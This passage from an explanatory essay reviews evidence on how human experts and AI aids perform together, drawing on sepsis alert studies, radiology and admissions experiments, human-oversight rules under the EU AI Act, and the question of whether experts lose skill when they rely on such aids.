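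The effect of pairing people with an AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. One team tested two tasks with the same screen layout and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, which was below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

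Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

Comparing people who use AI with the better of people alone and AI alone is a strict test, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better, and the law may forbid using the AI alone. But the result held up when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Combinations that divided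 the work did better, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Most studies don't measure how accurate the AI is alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies in which clinicians read scans with and without AI. With AI, they caught 79% of cancers instead of 66% and correctly cleared 87% of healthy patients instead of 82%, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant. A hospital choosing between AI-assisted radiologists and AI alone would also need to know how accurate the AI is without a radiologist.

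### Which score the admissions officers saw

Laboratory tasks are a weak guide to how professionals respond to a score at work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions season. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

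Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely didn't affect them. However, only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the data are compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise a typical applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

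The experiment doesn't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them sensibly while discounting small differences. If they ignored the scores, the model did little good or harm. The experiment also doesn't show whether the officers chose well, because there is no agreed answer to who deserved a place.

The officers were in a good position to resist a misleading score because they had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and scores didn't automatically determine admission. In Allegheny County, where a high score makes a home visit the default, the tool did change decisions.

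### Asking the expert first

An expert can record a judgement before seeing the aid's advice, which helps keep the expert's errors independent of the aid's. A radiologist who already knows that the AI suspects a tumour may look for signs of one, which makes the radiologist's reading less useful as a second opinion.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who saw an AI's findings from the start were more likely to agree with them than those who made their own judgement first. This difference was very small for life-threatening findings. The radiologists' accuracy improved only marginally. The AI was more accurate than they were, so following it could have helped them a good deal, but they also followed its mistakes.

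According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), judging a case before seeing the AI's advice makes people less likely to accept wrong advice, but experts who have already committed to a judgment also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing the AI's answer first or giving their own first. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%. The improvement from 75% to 82% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between 82%, 85% and 87% could be. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did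 about nine percentage points better.

The doctors' answers also seemed to influence the AI, although Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently. Software meant to give a second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model until it has finished its analysis.

When the aid is clearly better than the expert, these results give little reason to make the expert judge first every time. But having the expert judge first creates a record of what they would have decided alone, which most of the organisations described earlier lacked. An organisation that normally shows the advice first could hide it in one case out of 20 to find out whether its experts add anything.

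### Sending the expert only some cases

If every case goes to both the expert and the aid, the aid saves little labour. The alternative is for the aid to settle some cases alone and defer to the expert on others. It should hand a case over when the expected cost of its own error is greater than the expected cost of the expert's error plus the cost of the expert's time. Let $p_a$ and $p_e$ be the chances that the aid and the expert get a particular case wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the expert's time. The aid should hand the case over when

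$$p_a L > p_e L + c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p_a - p_e > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose the loss from a wrong answer equals the cost of 20 expert reviews, so that $c/L$ is 0.05. If the aid has a 30% chance of being wrong and the expert has a 10% chance, referring the case to the expert reduces the expected loss by the cost of four reviews and requires only one. If their chances of error are 40% and 38%, it reduces the expected loss by less than half the cost of a review. The review isn't worth its cost in the second case, even though the aid is more likely to be wrong, because the expert is only slightly more accurate.

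*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) includes a similar penalty in its analysis of X-ray readings, applied whenever a radiologist takes part. Many simpler systems refer cases based only on the aid's uncertainty, so they send experts cases that nobody can resolve.

In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposed letting AI read the scans it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them. Yet giving them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the assessments too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and it did harm when it was uncertain. The study supports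 Rajpurkar's proposal but didn't test it.

Having the aid defer uncertain cases to an expert works only if it can estimate its chance of error. In a broken-leg case, the aid may report high confidence because it lacks the decisive fact, so the case never reaches the expert who could notice that fact. A partial remedy is to also send experts a random sample of the high-confidence cases. If the aid's estimated accuracy on these cases is 99%, an expert who checks 200 should find about two errors. Finding ten would be a strong sign that the aid is overconfident.

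### Putting a nurse between the alert and the doctor

An expert can also filter an aid's warnings before they reach the decision-maker. Hospitals have tried this with alerts for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for those of less serious illnesses.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alert flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

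| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The alert fires 114 times and is right 16 times (14%). Even an alert that caught all 20 cases would produce 98 false alarms, because so many more patients don't have sepsis than do.

Now suppose a nurse checks each alert and passes on 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones. The doctor gets about 34 calls instead of 114, and 42% of them are right. But the nurse wrongly holds back alerts for one or two real cases and, at five minutes per alert, spends nine and a half hours checking. The filter saves doctors' time by using nurses' time, so a hospital that adds the task without adding staff may shift alert fatigue to the nurses.

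### How accurate the sepsis alerts are

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

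Even the correct warnings often gave doctors no new information. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives one reason. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already recognised.

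Epic released a better version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 stays in four American health systems. Each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The researchers set the alert level at each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

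| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case beginning within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The model had a lower specificity at the Oregon hospital than at MetroHealth, but a larger share of the patients it flagged there had sepsis because the condition was over three times as common. The last column looks much worse than the one before it because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number without making them more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest having bedside nurses or team meetings sort the true warnings from the false ones.

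### Sepsis alerts and deaths

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, earlier alerts had caused alarm fatigue without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital designed its next system, Sepsis Watch, around its rapid-response nurses, who already went to deteriorating patients throughout the building. The system went into use in the emergency department in November 2018.

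A nurse reviews the list on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about every patient who meets the criteria for sepsis or is at high risk. The senior doctor must independently confirm the diagnosis before the patient goes on the treatment list, which tracks whether staff complete each step on time. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that about 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven were at high risk. That means about 21 calls a day in a department with 200 daily visits, which seems manageable. Sendak and colleagues explain how the hospital made the system usable, but don't show that it saved lives.

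Nurses have more discretion with COMPOSER, an alert system that Boussina and colleagues (2024) describe in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. They decide whether to pass each alert on to a doctor, and did so for about 55% of them. After the system was introduced in an emergency setting, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. The hospitals did not randomise patients, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall.

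The evidence for TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a different weakness. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But doctors may respond fastest to patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise and treat. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system in May 2026 (HealthDay, *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors*, 2026).

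The largest randomised trial tested a much simpler alert, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2025) switched it on in a random order across wards in five Saudi hospitals. Under the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the doctors at the same time. Of the 29,442 patients on wards with the alert, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 on wards without it. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert.

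Some adjustment was necessary because more wards had the alert later in the trial, and the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. About 12% of patients on wards with the alert had COVID-19 when admitted, compared with 5% on the other wards. Still, as Critical Care Reviews points out, a benefit that appears only after adjustment depends on the statistical model being right. Dialysis was also more common on wards with the alert, as were infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that can spread after antibiotic treatment.

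Another randomised trial, of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, combined an alert to clinicians with an automatic message to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and that patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial compared the combination with standard care, so it can't show how much the pharmacist contributed. None of these studies compared sending alerts directly to doctors with sending the same alerts through a nurse, and a hospital would need that comparison before choosing who should screen them.

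### Looking after the tool

Experts can also improve an aid without reviewing individual cases, as the Shanghai pharmacists did when they revised a dosing rule. The Epic model needed its alert threshold set separately at each hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Somebody also has to notice when the inputs change or stop arriving, and Duke built software to monitor the data flowing into Sepsis Watch.

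However, the people who maintain an aid depend on those who use it. A nurse may be the first to notice that the alert keeps firing for patients recovering from surgery, but the maintainers will learn of it only if the nurse has an easy way to tell them. Maintenance also can't help a patient who has an unusual condition today. It is easy to count the patients maintenance reaches but harder to measure its effect on them, and the sepsis studies did not compare a well-maintained alert with a neglected one.

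### When review is empty

A person's approval adds nothing if that person can't find an error or can't act on one. Lack of time is a common reason. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right or begun to check it less carefully, and the falling rejection rate alone can't show which. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring.

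Reviewers also need information that the aid didn't use. Allegheny's screeners had the correct records, but a reviewer who checked the Minab target against the same outdated database would not have caught the error.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop a decision, and to be able to use it without being punished for every false alarm. At Davis-Besse, employees who had doubts about restarting the reactor couldn't delay the restart. A hospital that asks nurses to challenge doctors about sepsis needs to back the nurses when a patient turns out to have something else.

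Organisations can test their reviewers by planting known errors in training exercises and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, managers may overestimate how many errors their reviewers catch. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Rules that require human oversight

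In a 2022 paper, technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they often miss an algorithm's errors and override its correct decisions. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, since officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm, who may then take the blame for a system they didn't choose.

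Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both before the algorithm is used. The Colorado child-protection trial shows that people can use a score well. That result is consistent with Green's position, because the trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce, though few have anything like it.

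The European Union has nevertheless made human oversight a central requirement of its AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

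These rules deal with authority more clearly than with time or results. They don't specify how many cases one person may review in an hour or what share of errors that person must catch. A company might therefore technically comply by providing a stop button that its staff are too busy to use. Regulators have not yet shown how strictly they will interpret "effectively", because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

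### Whether experts lose their skill

Even a reviewer with time, information and authority has to recognise a mistake, and relying on an aid might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

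The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. But critics noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Some also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The study doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill, though it is a good reason to investigate whether this happens.

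Few trials could have detected such a loss. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They propose randomly assigning some people to use the aid throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. They would then measure changes in skill by comparing people who have just lost access to the aid with people who never had it. A colonoscopy trial designed this way could separate the effect of the AI from that of a busier clinic.

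Using an aid may also improve skill. Over ten weeks in Nairobi, clinical officers who used AI Consult came to need fewer of its warnings, though coaching may have helped. The results may have differed partly because Penda's officers wrote their own notes and plans before the model commented, while the Polish doctors saw the highlights as they searched. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it gives organisations another reason to have experts work through some cases before they see the aid's answer.
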